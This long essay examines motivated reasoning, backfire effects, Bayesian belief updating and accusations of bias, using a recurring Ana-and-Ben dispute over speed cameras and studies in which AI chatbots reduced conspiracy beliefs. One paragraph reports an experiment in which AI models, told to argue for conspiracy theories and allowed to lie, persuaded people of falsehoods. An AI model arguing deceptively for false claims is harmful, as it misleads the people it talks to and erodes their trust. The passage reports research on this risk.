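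Nyhan (2021) notes in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that corrections backfired in only two of the five experiments. According to *Processing political misinformation*, the weapons correction backfired in 2005, but in 2006 conservatives who read it revised their beliefs in the right direction. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives by then.

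Two other political scientists, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In an early version of their work, reported by Poynter (2016), they showed 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics and found a backfire on only one, the weapons in Iraq. *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) reports that by 2019 Wood and Porter had tested 52 issues on more than 10,000 people and failed to replicate the backfire effect. Nyhan now calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice". He and Reifler worked with Wood and Porter on a later study, in which correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported.

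Nyhan argues that false beliefs last anyway because corrections often wear off or never reach the people who need them. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States. By 2012 the figure had fallen back to its earlier level, while some politicians and commentators had kept repeating the myth. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. So when Ben hears somebody repeat a claim that journalists debunked years ago, he can't infer that she saw the debunking and rejected it.

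Corrections don't work equally well on every subject, and researchers still disagree about how well they work on some. A meta-analysis of corrections to false claims about science found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute that result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

### Moving in the same direction

Alexander Coppock, who repeated the death penalty experiment with Andrew Guess, has compared how opposed groups respond to the same information in many survey experiments. According to Velez and Liu's summary of his 2023 finding, people moved in the direction of the evidence by about the same amount, wherever they started. The evidence that people move in that direction is stronger than the evidence that they always move by equal amounts. In the death penalty experiment, studies favourable to the death penalty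 moved supporters further than opponents.

Bayes' rule doesn't require people to move by equal amounts either, at least when they report probabilities. Suppose Ana, Ben and an undecided neighbour all give a study the same weight, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Ana falls from 90% to 82%, the neighbour from 50% to 33%, and Ben from 30% to 18%. The neighbour has moved twice as far as Ana, and the gap between Ana and Ben has grown from 60 points to 64, although both moved in the same direction. Two camps can therefore respond properly to every study and still disagree as much as before, and each may take the lasting disagreement as proof that the other is ignoring the evidence.

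People can also change their views in the direction of the evidence even when they judge it one-sidedly. In *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation* (2017), Bardolph and Coulson had 124 students read arguments on issues such as animal testing and school uniforms. The students gave higher ratings to arguments they already agreed with, as students in the 1979 death penalty experiment did with studies. But on average, their support for a policy rose after they read arguments for it, fell after they read arguments against it, and did not change after they read a mixture. Someone who saw only the ratings might have expected the two sides to move apart.

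### Evidence that answers a person's own reasons

Conspiracy theories seem like a hard test, because believers often treat contrary evidence as part of the plot. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to persuade believers had failed because the evidence was too weak or did not address what each believer found convincing. If someone thinks the moon landings were a hoax because the flag seemed to wave, hearing about moon rocks gives her little reason to change her mind. It is more relevant to tell her that the flag had a rod along its top edge.

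No human expert could prepare such answers for every theory, so Costello and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-4 Turbo. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. The model condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. After a three-round conversation in which the model argued against the theory by responding to their reasons, they rated the statement again. Other participants talked to the model about something unrelated, so the researchers could check whether beliefs would have fallen anyway.

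The conversations reduced belief by about 20% of its starting level, and the reduction was still there two months later. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that *Science* published a warning about the study in 2026, after Costello and colleagues reported that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public data contained stray rows. The corrected data they released that September cover 2,044 believers and show about the same reduction. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

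Later experiments removed one feature of the conversations at a time to find out why they worked. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two studies with 2,193 believers, whose starting confidence averaged about 81 out of 100.

| Study | What the AI model did | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argued against the theory, as in 2024 | 10.9 points |
| 1 | Informed without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
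| 1 | Gave replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Argued in what participants were told was a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Argued after participants were told it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Argued against the theory, using a newer model | 14.6 |
| 2 | Sent one tailored message and no more | 11.8 |
| 2 | Talked about something unrelated | 1.4 |

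Only removing the evidence made a large difference. In that version the model still said the theory was false, but it mostly told stories and asked people to think of those affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. The studies could detect only large differences, so friendliness or back-and-forth conversation may still help a little. Participants who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but those with low trust still moved by more than 10 points. In another experiment, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs by a similar amount.

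These results strongly suggest that conspiracy believers can respond to evidence. Even among people who said the theory was very important to how they saw the world, belief fell 9.8 points more than in the group that talked about something unrelated. But the participants were online volunteers and may not have included the most committed believers. Most of them also still believed the theory to some degree. In the second study, 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the belief scale and had the full conversation ended below it.

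People can also be argued into a false belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with AI models. The researchers told the models to argue either for or against the theory and allowed them to lie. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for arguing against the conspiracy. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it argued for the conspiracy. Someone who changes her mind after a conversation is therefore open to argument, but may not be good at telling sound arguments from false ones.

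### Calm and hostile counterarguments

Defenders of the backfire effect can object that most experiments use subjects people hardly care about. Yamil Velez, who trained in the department where Taber and Lodge developed their account of motivated reasoning, explains in *The Fairest Test* that he wanted to give the theory the most generous test possible. To meet this objection, he and Patrick Liu asked people to name a political issue they cared deeply about and their position on it, then had an AI model write arguments for or against that position.

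People chose issues that mattered to them, and in the first experiment their average certainty was 97 out of 100. They criticised opposing arguments more often than supporting ones, and some were told not to worry about accuracy. Even so, people who read opposing arguments did not become more extreme in either of the first two experiments, and in some comparisons they became slightly less certain. In the third, a passionate but civil rebuttal lowered people's agreement with their own position by half a point on a seven-point scale.

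Velez and Liu then told the model to use emotional language to attack what the person had said. One reply to a supporter of free public universities called the idea "absolutely absurd" and told people to stop expecting handouts. Many participants were already at the top of the usual scales, so the researchers measured how willing people were to defend their position in public and to make sacrifices for it. The attack raised both. In the final experiment, which compared hostile and calm arguments, the hostile ones made people more willing to make sacrifices for their position but not more willing to defend it. The calm ones made people less willing to defend it.

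This is the best evidence that arguing with people can make them more stubborn, but it doesn't show that they became more confident that they were right. An insult from a stranger may make someone more willing to fight for a position without making her think it more likely to be true. She may also reasonably take the insult as a sign that her opponent has no better argument. If Ben opens by telling Ana that she can't bear to have been wrong, he may make her defend cameras more fiercely and then mistake her anger for a refusal to consider the study.

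### Partygate

Evidence outside an experiment is rarely so carefully matched to its audience. But sometimes a single piece is hard to explain away, as in Partygate, the British scandal over gatherings in government buildings during the COVID-19 lockdowns. *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?* (Onishi, 2026) uses the unexpected release of a video about the scandal during a nationally representative survey to study how voters responded.

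After the release, even supporters of the governing Conservative Party thought less of its handling of the pandemic, liked the party less and were less likely to say they would vote for it. Independents responded similarly. Supporters of the opposing party hardly changed their views, probably because their opinion of the government was already very low. Onishi argues that partisans have less scope for motivated reasoning when there is clear evidence of serious misconduct and it is clear which party is responsible.

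In this case, the people who welcomed the news changed their beliefs least. Anyone who judged openness to evidence only by how far beliefs moved would have called them closed-minded. But if two people both give a video a likelihood ratio of 5, the one who was already 97% sure that ministers broke the rules moves only to 99%, while the one who started at 40% moves to 77%.

Party supporters also accept less dramatic corrections. In *Would I lie to you?*, Prike, Reason and colleagues (2023) showed 470 Labour and Conservative supporters real statements by four members of parliament, followed by fact-checks. Afterwards, people believed the false statements less, even when the politician belonged to their own party, and were less willing to vote for that politician. Each fact-check included a clear verdict on whether the statement was true and a reminder of the person's earlier rating, so some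 people may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it.

### Why a motivated person moves too

Costello and colleagues conclude in *Just the Facts* that their results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of motivated reasoning, in which believers are blind to evidence. They are right, but few psychologists who study motivated reasoning rely on the strong version. In Kunda's account, even motivated people need a persuasive case for the conclusion they want. A conversation that answers each of their reasons leaves them without that case, so it should move a motivated believer as well as an unmotivated one. Carla, despite her wishes, gave up her belief as readily as Ana did.

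How far people move is more informative, but only if we know how far they should have moved. In the second *Just the Facts* study, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9. If those were one person's probabilities, she would have treated the conversation with the chatbot as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.47. Ana and Ben gave the county's study a ratio of 0.18, so she would have given a detailed rebuttal of her reasons much less weight than they gave one fairly reliable study. She may have been protecting her belief, or she may have doubted what the chatbot told her, which is reasonable because similar models can argue persuasively for false theories.

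Ben therefore has little basis for saying that nothing would change Ana's mind. He has shown her one study, while her confidence rests on a dozen others that he has not discussed with her. If he calmly went through those with her and found serious flaws in most of them, she would find it much harder to defend not changing her view at all.

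## Which signs in someone's arguments point to motivated reasoning?

Ben will probably never go through Ana's dozen studies with her, so he usually has to judge by how she argues: which studies she praises, what faults she finds in the others, and how sure she says she is from one month to the next. Philosophers, economists and bloggers have suggested signs of motivated reasoning to look for. Five of these signs have a good rationale, but people who only want the truth can show any of them.

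### Strict with one study and lenient with another

In Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing stays the same thing over time, so the cow is no longer the one the rancher owned. Yet when he puts his money in the bank, he expects to get it back. Alexander calls this an **isolated demand for rigor**, a strict standard that someone applies only where it suits them. He does not object when the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubts the statistics behind IQ, because Shalizi is just as strict about everything else.

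Alexander suggests asking whether the person would use the same argument on other subjects. When Ana complained that the county's study covered only two years, Ben could have asked what she thinks of two-year studies of seat belts, or reminded her of the two-year study of cameras that she praised.

But Ana may have a good reason to treat the two studies differently. Suppose crashes are so rare that a two-year study has only a 40% chance of finding a reduction if cameras work, and a 5% chance of finding one by accident if they don't. A two-year study that finds fewer crashes then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.05 = 8. One that finds no reduction has a ratio of 0.60/0.95 = 0.63, which would lower her confidence only from 90% to 85%. In that case she can reasonably discount the unfavourable study as too short while giving the favourable one much more weight. She can't use this defence for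 the kind of study she and Ben had agreed on, which was equally likely to err in either direction. She can use it elsewhere if she judges short studies the same way on questions where she has no side.

People also apply double standards when they have nothing to protect. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked 237 Americans to solve five short logic problems and write an argument for each answer. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and with someone else's answer and argument. On one problem, the researchers had switched the two, so the reminder showed an answer the participant had not given, and the participant's own answer and argument appeared as someone else's.

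When the researchers explained the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Of those who hadn't, 56% had rejected their own argument. They judged their arguments more accurately than they had when writing them, rejecting 66% of those for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. A second experiment with 174 people gave similar results.

Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the people who noticed the switch tended to have done well on the problems, so some of the others may not have been paying attention. Inattention might explain why they kept whichever answer the screen said was theirs, but it doesn't easily explain why they rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones. Trouche and colleagues give a more likely reason, that people examine an argument closely when they disagree with its conclusion and lazily when they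 agree. Hardly anybody wants a logic problem to have a particular answer, so Ana's double standard could come from ordinary laziness about arguments on her own side.

### Excuses that predict nothing

Ana blamed the raised speed limit for the county's result. If two more studies go against her and she blames something new each time, Ben will suspect that she is making excuses. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of when it is reasonable to defend a theory this way. He observed that when a prediction fails, scientists usually change an auxiliary assumption rather than abandon the theory's central claims, and he thought they were right to.

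Lakatos judged changes to a theory's assumptions by what they lead to. In a progressive research programme, the new assumptions predict things nobody expected, and some of these predictions come true. Astronomers did this when they saved Newton's theory by predicting Neptune. In a degenerating programme, each new assumption explains only the latest failure. One of his examples was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society. When it came in Russia, Marxists explained the failure afterwards.

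Suppose Ana blames the speed limit for the first unfavourable study and an icy winter for the second, and responds to the third by saying that drivers had also begun to slow down on roads without cameras. Any of these explanations could be true, and each implies something Ben could look up. If ice was the problem, crashes should have risen in neighbouring counties that have no cameras. If the speed limit was the problem, roads where it stayed the same should have become safer. If Ana points out these implications and accepts what the records show, she is doing what the astronomers did. Ben has better grounds for suspicion if she drops each explanation as soon as the next study arrives and never mentions what else it implies.

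Conspiracy theories are the extreme case, because a believer can use them to explain any result. Hansson (2018), in *How connected are the major forms of irrationality?*, notes that promoters of pseudoscience often use them to explain why scientific journals won't publish their work. But suspecting a cover-up is not always an excuse. Dan's suspicion of the city's evaluators implied how often they would publish favourable reports, and he gave it up when they published fewer than it implied.

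Some correct assumptions take decades to test, so an honest person may go a long time without results that support hers. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and he allowed scientists to stay with one as long as they admitted its poor record. Paul Feyerabend replied that if waiting a little is reasonable, it is hard to say why waiting longer isn't. Lakatos never gave a satisfactory answer, so Ben can't use this sign to decide when Ana should give up. He can still notice whether she admits that she has had to explain away three results in a row.

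### Moving the goalposts

Ben might ask Ana what would change her mind. If she can't name anything, he will conclude that nothing would. The question is a good one because a result can support a belief only if a different result would have counted against it. If no result could lower Ana's confidence in cameras, then no result should raise it, and she can't use her dozen studies as support.

Someone can also name a standard of evidence and then replace it once it is met. Slate Star Codex describes an imaginary official, the Science Czar, who reviews research on the minimum wage. When a team finds that the minimum wage helps the economy, with a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in 20, he asks for one in 100. When the team manages that, he asks for a randomised trial, and after the trial he worries that other teams may have got different results and not published them.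 Then a study of six restaurants in Ohio finds a slight trend in the opposite direction that isn't statistically significant, and he declares the debate over. Each of his earlier requests was reasonable, and they look suspicious only once he accepts much weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion.

Tobacco companies have tried to set a standard of evidence that suited them. According to *Denialism* (Diethelm and McKee, 2009), Philip Morris promoted a code of Good Epidemiological Practice in the early 1990s under which an odds ratio of 2 or less would be too weak to show that an exposure causes a disease. An odds ratio compares the odds of disease among people with the exposure and people without it. If 15 in 1,000 people who breathe others' smoke get a disease and 10 in 1,000 of the rest do, the odds ratio is about 1.5, so the code would reject this evidence however many people the researchers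 studied. Small ratios do call for caution, because other differences between the two groups can easily produce them, but a fixed cut-off also dismisses those that researchers have confirmed repeatedly and in different ways. No epidemiological body would agree to the code, yet British American Tobacco was still using the criterion in 2008 to dispute the risk of passive smoking.

Standards of evidence can also change for good reasons. West (2016), writing on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, points out that in a young science nobody may yet know what would settle a question. He doubts that, ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, even educated people could have said what would prove evolution. Researchers also discover new kinds of error, and then it is right to ask for studies that avoid them.

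Ana may also be unable to name a study that would change her mind because no single study should. To bring her from 90% to below 50%, a study would need a likelihood ratio smaller than 1/9, or 0.11, and the county's study had a ratio of 0.18. If Ben asks what one study would persuade her, she can truthfully say that no single study like the county's would. If he asks how many it would take, she should say two. Ben can learn more from that answer than from a refusal, though people have sometimes publicly promised to accept a result and then rejected it.

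### Confidence that stays put

After three independent unfavourable studies, Ana should be only 5% sure that cameras work, so Ben has a strong case if she still says 90%.

Alexander sees the same thing in medicine. Someone gets excited about a new study showing that selenium cures cancer, then hears that twenty earlier experiments found no such effect. He replies that perhaps the investigators were biased or chose the wrong patients, and that most medical studies are wrong anyway. Those objections may apply to the twenty experiments, but they may apply equally to the study he likes. If he thinks nine in ten medical studies are wrong, he should start by doubting the new one.

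Someone's confidence might also barely move for innocent reasons. The studies may share a flaw, she may have earlier evidence that Ben doesn't know about, or she may be poor at judging how strong evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in a controlled experiment, and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone like this could barely change her mind after hearing three good studies, then change it noticeably after a neighbour's anecdote. Ben would need to know how she responded to strong evidence for her own side. If it moved her a long way, a general tendency to underreact to strong evidence isn't the explanation.

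Ben also needs to know her actual confidence, because Ana can truthfully say "I still think they work" at 90% and at 61%.

### Changes of mind that go nowhere

Suppose Ana starts again at 50%. Over four reports she goes up to 80%, back to 50%, up to 80% and back to 50%, ending no surer than she began. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test based on the idea that this pattern should be rare if she is updating rationally. The test needs only her stated confidence over time, so people can use it without agreeing on how strong the evidence in the reports was.

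They compare two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's confidence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is her confidence, so it is 0.25 at 50% and 0 when she is certain. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives. In one of their examples, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and says how likely it is that both will be heads:

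| Tosses | Her confidence in two heads | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Average | | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The proof takes a few lines. If her confidence goes from p to q in one step, then:

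movement − reduction = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A person who follows Bayes' rule can't expect her confidence to rise or fall, so on average q equals p and the difference is zero. This holds at every step, so it also holds for the total.

Ana's movement is 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, and her reduction in uncertainty is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. This gap is only a hint of faulty updating, because it comes from a single path. If the reports came from a source that is right 80% of the time, a perfect reasoner who received a favourable, an unfavourable, a favourable and an unfavourable report, in that order, would give exactly Ana's answers. After four reports from such a source, about one perfect reasoner in ten would have the same movement and reduction as Ana.

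Augenblick and Rabin prove that someone who starts at 50% and reasons correctly has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. Ana would need 23 swings of 30 points to pass that figure. Based on numerical work, Augenblick and Rabin believe the real limit is closer to 1.31, which Ana would still need 15 swings to pass.

It is even harder to show that one person's beliefs have moved too little. Suppose a candidate will win an election unless he makes a gaffe in the last 100 days, and he has an even chance of avoiding one. Each day without a gaffe makes an observer slightly surer that he will win. If he wins, she will have gone from 50% to certainty by reasoning perfectly, but her total movement, the sum of her squared daily changes in belief, will be only about 0.003. So Ben can't accuse Ana of bias just because she became sure of something without ever wavering.

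The test becomes useful with many paths. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who received 100 reports each and gave their existing belief about 20% too much weight, which is how they model confirmation bias. The test detected the error 38% of the time with 10 paths, 76% with 30, and almost always with 100. They then applied it to nearly 600,000 real forecasts of world events by 3,408 volunteers. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, which is closer to fickleness than to stubbornness. Those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among people who forecast often. The test can therefore be informative about an individual when there is enough data, but few people record their confidence often enough on subjects like speed cameras.

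Failing the test doesn't show that someone wants a particular conclusion either. A baseball website's program for estimating each team's chance of winning during a game has no favourite team, but it failed the test on data from 11,753 games because its estimates moved about 7% too little. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that it may be relying on out-of-date games or ignoring information it used earlier.

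Passing the test doesn't rule out motivated reasoning either. The factor 2p − 1 is zero at 50%, so the test can't detect an error in a step that starts there, even if someone always goes from 50% to 75%. In the simulations, it was also no better than chance at catching people who reasoned correctly from a starting belief of 60% that should have been 50%. The test could therefore easily miss a wish like Carla's, which acts only through her starting belief.

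Ben can check more directly for a one-sided drift. Before the county's study, Ana was 90% confident. She should have expected a 78% chance of a favourable result, which would have raised her confidence to 98%, and a 22% chance of an unfavourable one, which would have lowered it to 61%. Weighted by those chances, the two outcomes average 90%, where she started. If she says instead that an unfavourable result would lower her only to 88%, the average is 96%, so she expects the study to make her more confident on average before she has seen the result. Dorst would reply that this can be reasonable when the evidence is hard to interpret, but Ana and Ben had agreed on how strong the evidence was.

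### How little one sign proves

Suppose Ben thinks there is a 30% chance that Ana is reasoning from a wish, and he then catches her in a double standard. If that is twice as common among people with a wish as among people without one, Bayes' rule gives:

3/7 × 2 = 6/7, which is a probability of 46%.

It is still more likely than not that she has no such bias. For Ben to be 90% sure that she does, the sign would have to be 21 times as common among biased people as among unbiased people. Nobody has measured how much more common any of these signs are among biased people, and given the experiment with the switched arguments, twice as common looks like a generous estimate for double standards.

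Several signs may be little more informative than one, because they often have the same cause. If Ana distrusts the police records, she will blame them for each unfavourable result, stay confident as the results pile up, and refuse to name any study based on them that would change her mind. If the signs were independent and each twice as common among biased people, two would raise Ben's estimate to 63% and all five would raise it to 93%. But suppose 80% of unbiased people who show one of these signs also show another, compared with 90% of biased people. The second sign then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and raises Ben's estimate from 46% to 49%.

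Ben can also fool himself by waiting for Ana to slip. Suppose an unbiased person uses a double standard in one argument out of ten and a biased person in two out of ten. If Ben argues with Ana twenty times and counts even one double standard against her, he will catch her 88% of the time if she is unbiased and 99% of the time if she is biased. If he started out 30% sure that she was biased, catching her should raise that only to about 33%. How often she does it is much better evidence than whether she ever does, but to judge whether her rate is high, he would have to keep the same count for people who agree with him.

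### Checklists of science denial

Diethelm and McKee, an anti-smoking campaigner and a public health researcher, define denialism as the use of rhetoric to make it look as if there is a legitimate debate when there is none. They propose that scientists look for five signs of it together: claims of conspiracy, use of fake experts, selective use of evidence, impossible demands on research, and misrepresentation or faulty logic. As an example of selective use of evidence, they describe how opponents of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine kept citing a paper on 12 children that suggested a possible link with autism, even after 10 of its 13 authors had retracted that suggestion.

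The philosopher Hansson gives a similar list for pseudoscience in general, and adds a sign that he finds mainly in science denial, inventing false controversies. Astrologers and homeopaths usually play down their conflict with mainstream science, while people who reject climate science or the harm done by smoking claim that scientists disagree with each other when they don't.

These checklists describe organised campaigns well. In the 1980s a Philip Morris executive devised a plan to recruit friendly scientists, whom the company called "Whitecoats", and most of this work went through front organisations that hid their links to the industry. But this is evidence of a strategy, and people who carry out a strategy may know full well that smoking kills. Diethelm and McKee themselves attribute denialism to motives as different as greed, faith and eccentricity. Someone who repeats a campaign's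 claims in good faith will also show many of the signs on the checklists, because she learned her arguments from the campaign.

West objects that the marks can't show which side is in denial. Conspiracy theories and bad logic turn up on both sides of any long public dispute. Recognising a fake expert or a cherry-picked paper requires knowing the subject, and the people who know it best are often the most polarised. That leaves scientific consensus to decide the matter, but he argues that social pressure can produce something that looks like consensus. West was writing as a critic in the climate dispute, but he is right about the logic. If denialism means faking a debate where there is no legitimate one, somebody has to establish that first. The same is true of Hansson's definition, which counts a doctrine as pseudoscience only if it is too unreliable to trust at all.

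This does little harm when the evidence is as strong as it is that HIV causes AIDS, but it matters more in borderline cases. Reason's *If You Question the Deadliness of Secondhand Smoke* complains that Diethelm and McKee put people who doubt the dangers of secondhand smoke in the same class as Holocaust deniers. Contessa (2025), in *Science Denial*, argues that the term covers several different phenomena, and doubts that any one of them deserves all the alarm. Even the worst cases can start reasonably. An article in New Humanist suggests that Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who denied that HIV causes AIDS, arguably began with legitimate doubts about the drug industry and then kept his view long after others had answered them.

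The form of an argument is also a poor guide because, according to *In the ‘Twilight Zone’*, people who challenge science often use the ordinary tools of scientific criticism. A few signs don't depend on who is right, however. It is wrong for either side to hide who paid for a study, or to cite a claim without mentioning that its authors have withdrawn it. If both sides do these things, as West says, that is a reason to check both.

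Diethelm and McKee advise scientists who meet denialism to stop debating the subject and expose the denialists' tactics instead. Ben would be unwise to try this with Ana, because she has alleged no conspiracy and he can check her objection about the speed limit. The sign that best fits their dispute is selective use of evidence, and Ben is the one who shows it, because he thinks one study settles a question on which a dozen earlier ones found the opposite.

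## Why do accusations of bias so rarely settle a dispute?

Ben could show that Ana had lowered her confidence too little only because they had agreed, before anyone knew the result, that the county's study was 70% likely to be reliable. People in public disputes seldom make such agreements. Suppose that Ana and Ben didn't, and that Ben now says 70% while Ana says 40%, because the county studied so few roads. Each can work out what both of them should believe:

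| Chance that cameras work | If the study was 70% likely to be reliable | If it was 40% likely to be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, starting from 90% | 61% | 79% |
| Ben, starting from 30% | 7% | 16% |

Ana says 79% and Ben says 7%. By Ben's estimate of the study, Ana is 18 points too high, and by Ana's estimate, Ben is 9 points too low. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, so each can argue from their own estimate that the other has misjudged the evidence.

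Ben's argument that Ana is biased is circular because it assumes the study deserved more weight than she gave it, which she denies. He could look for independent evidence, such as how often the same team's earlier findings held up, but Ana may weigh that record differently too. If they ever agreed on how strong the study was, he could use arithmetic to show her how much it should change her view, without mentioning her campaign.

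### Accusers and their own bias

Ben could still be a useful judge of Ana if he were more objective than she is. Most people think they are more objective than others, a tendency psychologists call the **bias blind spot**. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own tendency to show these biases at an average of 5.31, and the average American's at 6.75. Students in another class rated themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85, and travellers at San Francisco airport also thought themselves less biased than other travellers.

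Vanity doesn't fully explain why people see less bias in themselves than in others, because the second class and the travellers didn't claim to procrastinate less than others or to be less afraid of public speaking. People notice when they are putting off work, but a biased judgement feels the same to them as an unbiased one.

In another of their studies, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student. After reading that most people do this, they said how an accurate measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 admitted that they had flattered themselves. Some of the others were probably right, since about half of any group is better than its middle member. But if around 45 of the 91 students deserved their high ratings, more than 30 of the 79 did not.

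Pronin (2006) attributes the blind spot partly to how people check themselves for bias. They look inward and find none, but they judge other people by what those people say and do. If Kunda is right that motivated people feel objective, looking inward won't show Ana whether she is biased, and Ben won't learn whether his speeding fines matter by asking himself.

The other source is **naive realism**, the assumption that one sees things as they are and that any fair-minded person with the same facts would agree. A naive realist concludes that anyone who disagrees must be uninformed or biased. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross accept that the blind spot may also help people think well of themselves.

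Explaining a bias to people may not help them correct it. In *I AM Being Fair*, Frantz (2006) induced people to let their liking for someone sway their judgement, but they reported that it had not influenced them. In a further study, she explained this bias and asked people to correct for it, but they failed to.

### Disagreement as a sign of bias

If disagreement makes people suspect bias, an accusation may show little more than how far apart the two sides are. The psychologists Kennedy and Pronin tested this link in *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008). According to Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, participants read a university president's views on affirmative action, and the more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. Whether the researchers made her position moderate or extreme had no significant effect.

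Ben's confidence in his own view gives him a reason to suspect that anyone who rejects it has made a mistake, just as Ana's prior gave her a reason to doubt the county's study. But Ana can reason the same way about him, so the suspicion can't show which of them is biased.

Kennedy and Pronin also asked people how they would deal with a senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. Nearly everybody preferred cooperation overall, but people were more inclined to attack the senator's credibility and less inclined to listen to his points if a psychological profile described him as prone to bias. Participants also saw an aggressive opponent as more biased than a cooperative one. Kennedy and Pronin call this a "bias-perception conflict spiral". Their participants only imagined the quarrel, and people who know each other may be more forgiving. Still, if Ben opens with his accusation, Ana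 will probably take it as a sign of his bias.

People also overestimate how biased their opponents are. In *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, Reins and Wiegmann had Democrats and Republicans read about fictional politicians who misled an interviewer, some with false statements and others with literally true ones. Participants judged whether each politician had lied, and were only slightly more lenient toward members of their own party.

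In the second of two experiments, 640 people also predicted how others would answer. Democrats expected Republicans to treat the two parties' politicians differently, by 2.4 standard deviations for misleading statements and 1.5 for plain lies. Republicans expected Democrats' treatment to differ by 1.6 and 1.1 standard deviations, respectively. Participants overestimated even their own party's bias.

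The invented politicians spoke about fairly neutral subjects, such as unemployment, so the bias may be larger on more divisive ones. In research reported by Carnegie Mellon University, partisans were most charitable towards falsehoods that advanced their own side's policies on matters such as immigration and gun control. But Ben may well have guessed too high when, before hearing any of Ana's arguments, he put the chance that she was reasoning from a wish at 30%.

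Accusations of falsehood are unreliable too. In *People rely on their existing political beliefs to identify election misinformation*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 38 Australians to send in examples of political misinformation they came across in the week before the 2025 federal election. Their most common reasons for choosing an item were that it contradicted what they already knew (28%) and that it seemed biased (22%). They had checked with an outside source or someone they trusted in only 4% of cases.

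A professional fact-checker found that 37% of the items participants had sent in as misinformation were true and only 10% were false. One participant had rejected an advertisement that correctly cited figures on the fall in Australians' disposable income, because they believed the Labor government had managed the economy well. People were most certain of their accusations when an item contradicted their existing knowledge. Participants did better than the first two percentages suggest, since the fact-checker judged another 24% misleading, 14% unsupported by evidence and 12% missing context. The sample was 156 items, and a different fact-checker might have sorted some of them differently. The daily request for examples may also have led people to send in doubtful ones.

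### Saying things without believing them

An accusation of bias also doesn't apply if the accused doesn't believe what she says. Ana might be speaking for the road-safety group, but people sometimes say things they don't believe even when nobody has asked them to represent a side. After Donald Trump claimed that his 2017 inauguration had drawn a larger crowd than Barack Obama's, the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the two crowds and asked which was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose the obviously smaller one, compared with 4% of Democrats. Most of those Republicans probably didn't misread the photographs. Researchers call this **expressive responding**, answering a question to support one's side.

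Paying people for correct answers reduces partisan differences in how they answer factual questions. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) describes experiments in which the political scientist Markus Prior and colleagues asked Americans about the economy, including the unemployment rate and the price of petrol. Unpaid participants gave wrong answers that flattered their own party 12 percentage points more often than wrong answers that flattered the other. Paying $1 or $2 for each correct answer halved the difference to 6 points. Across several dozen American experiments that tried to make people answer less like partisans, the usual reduction is closer to a quarter.

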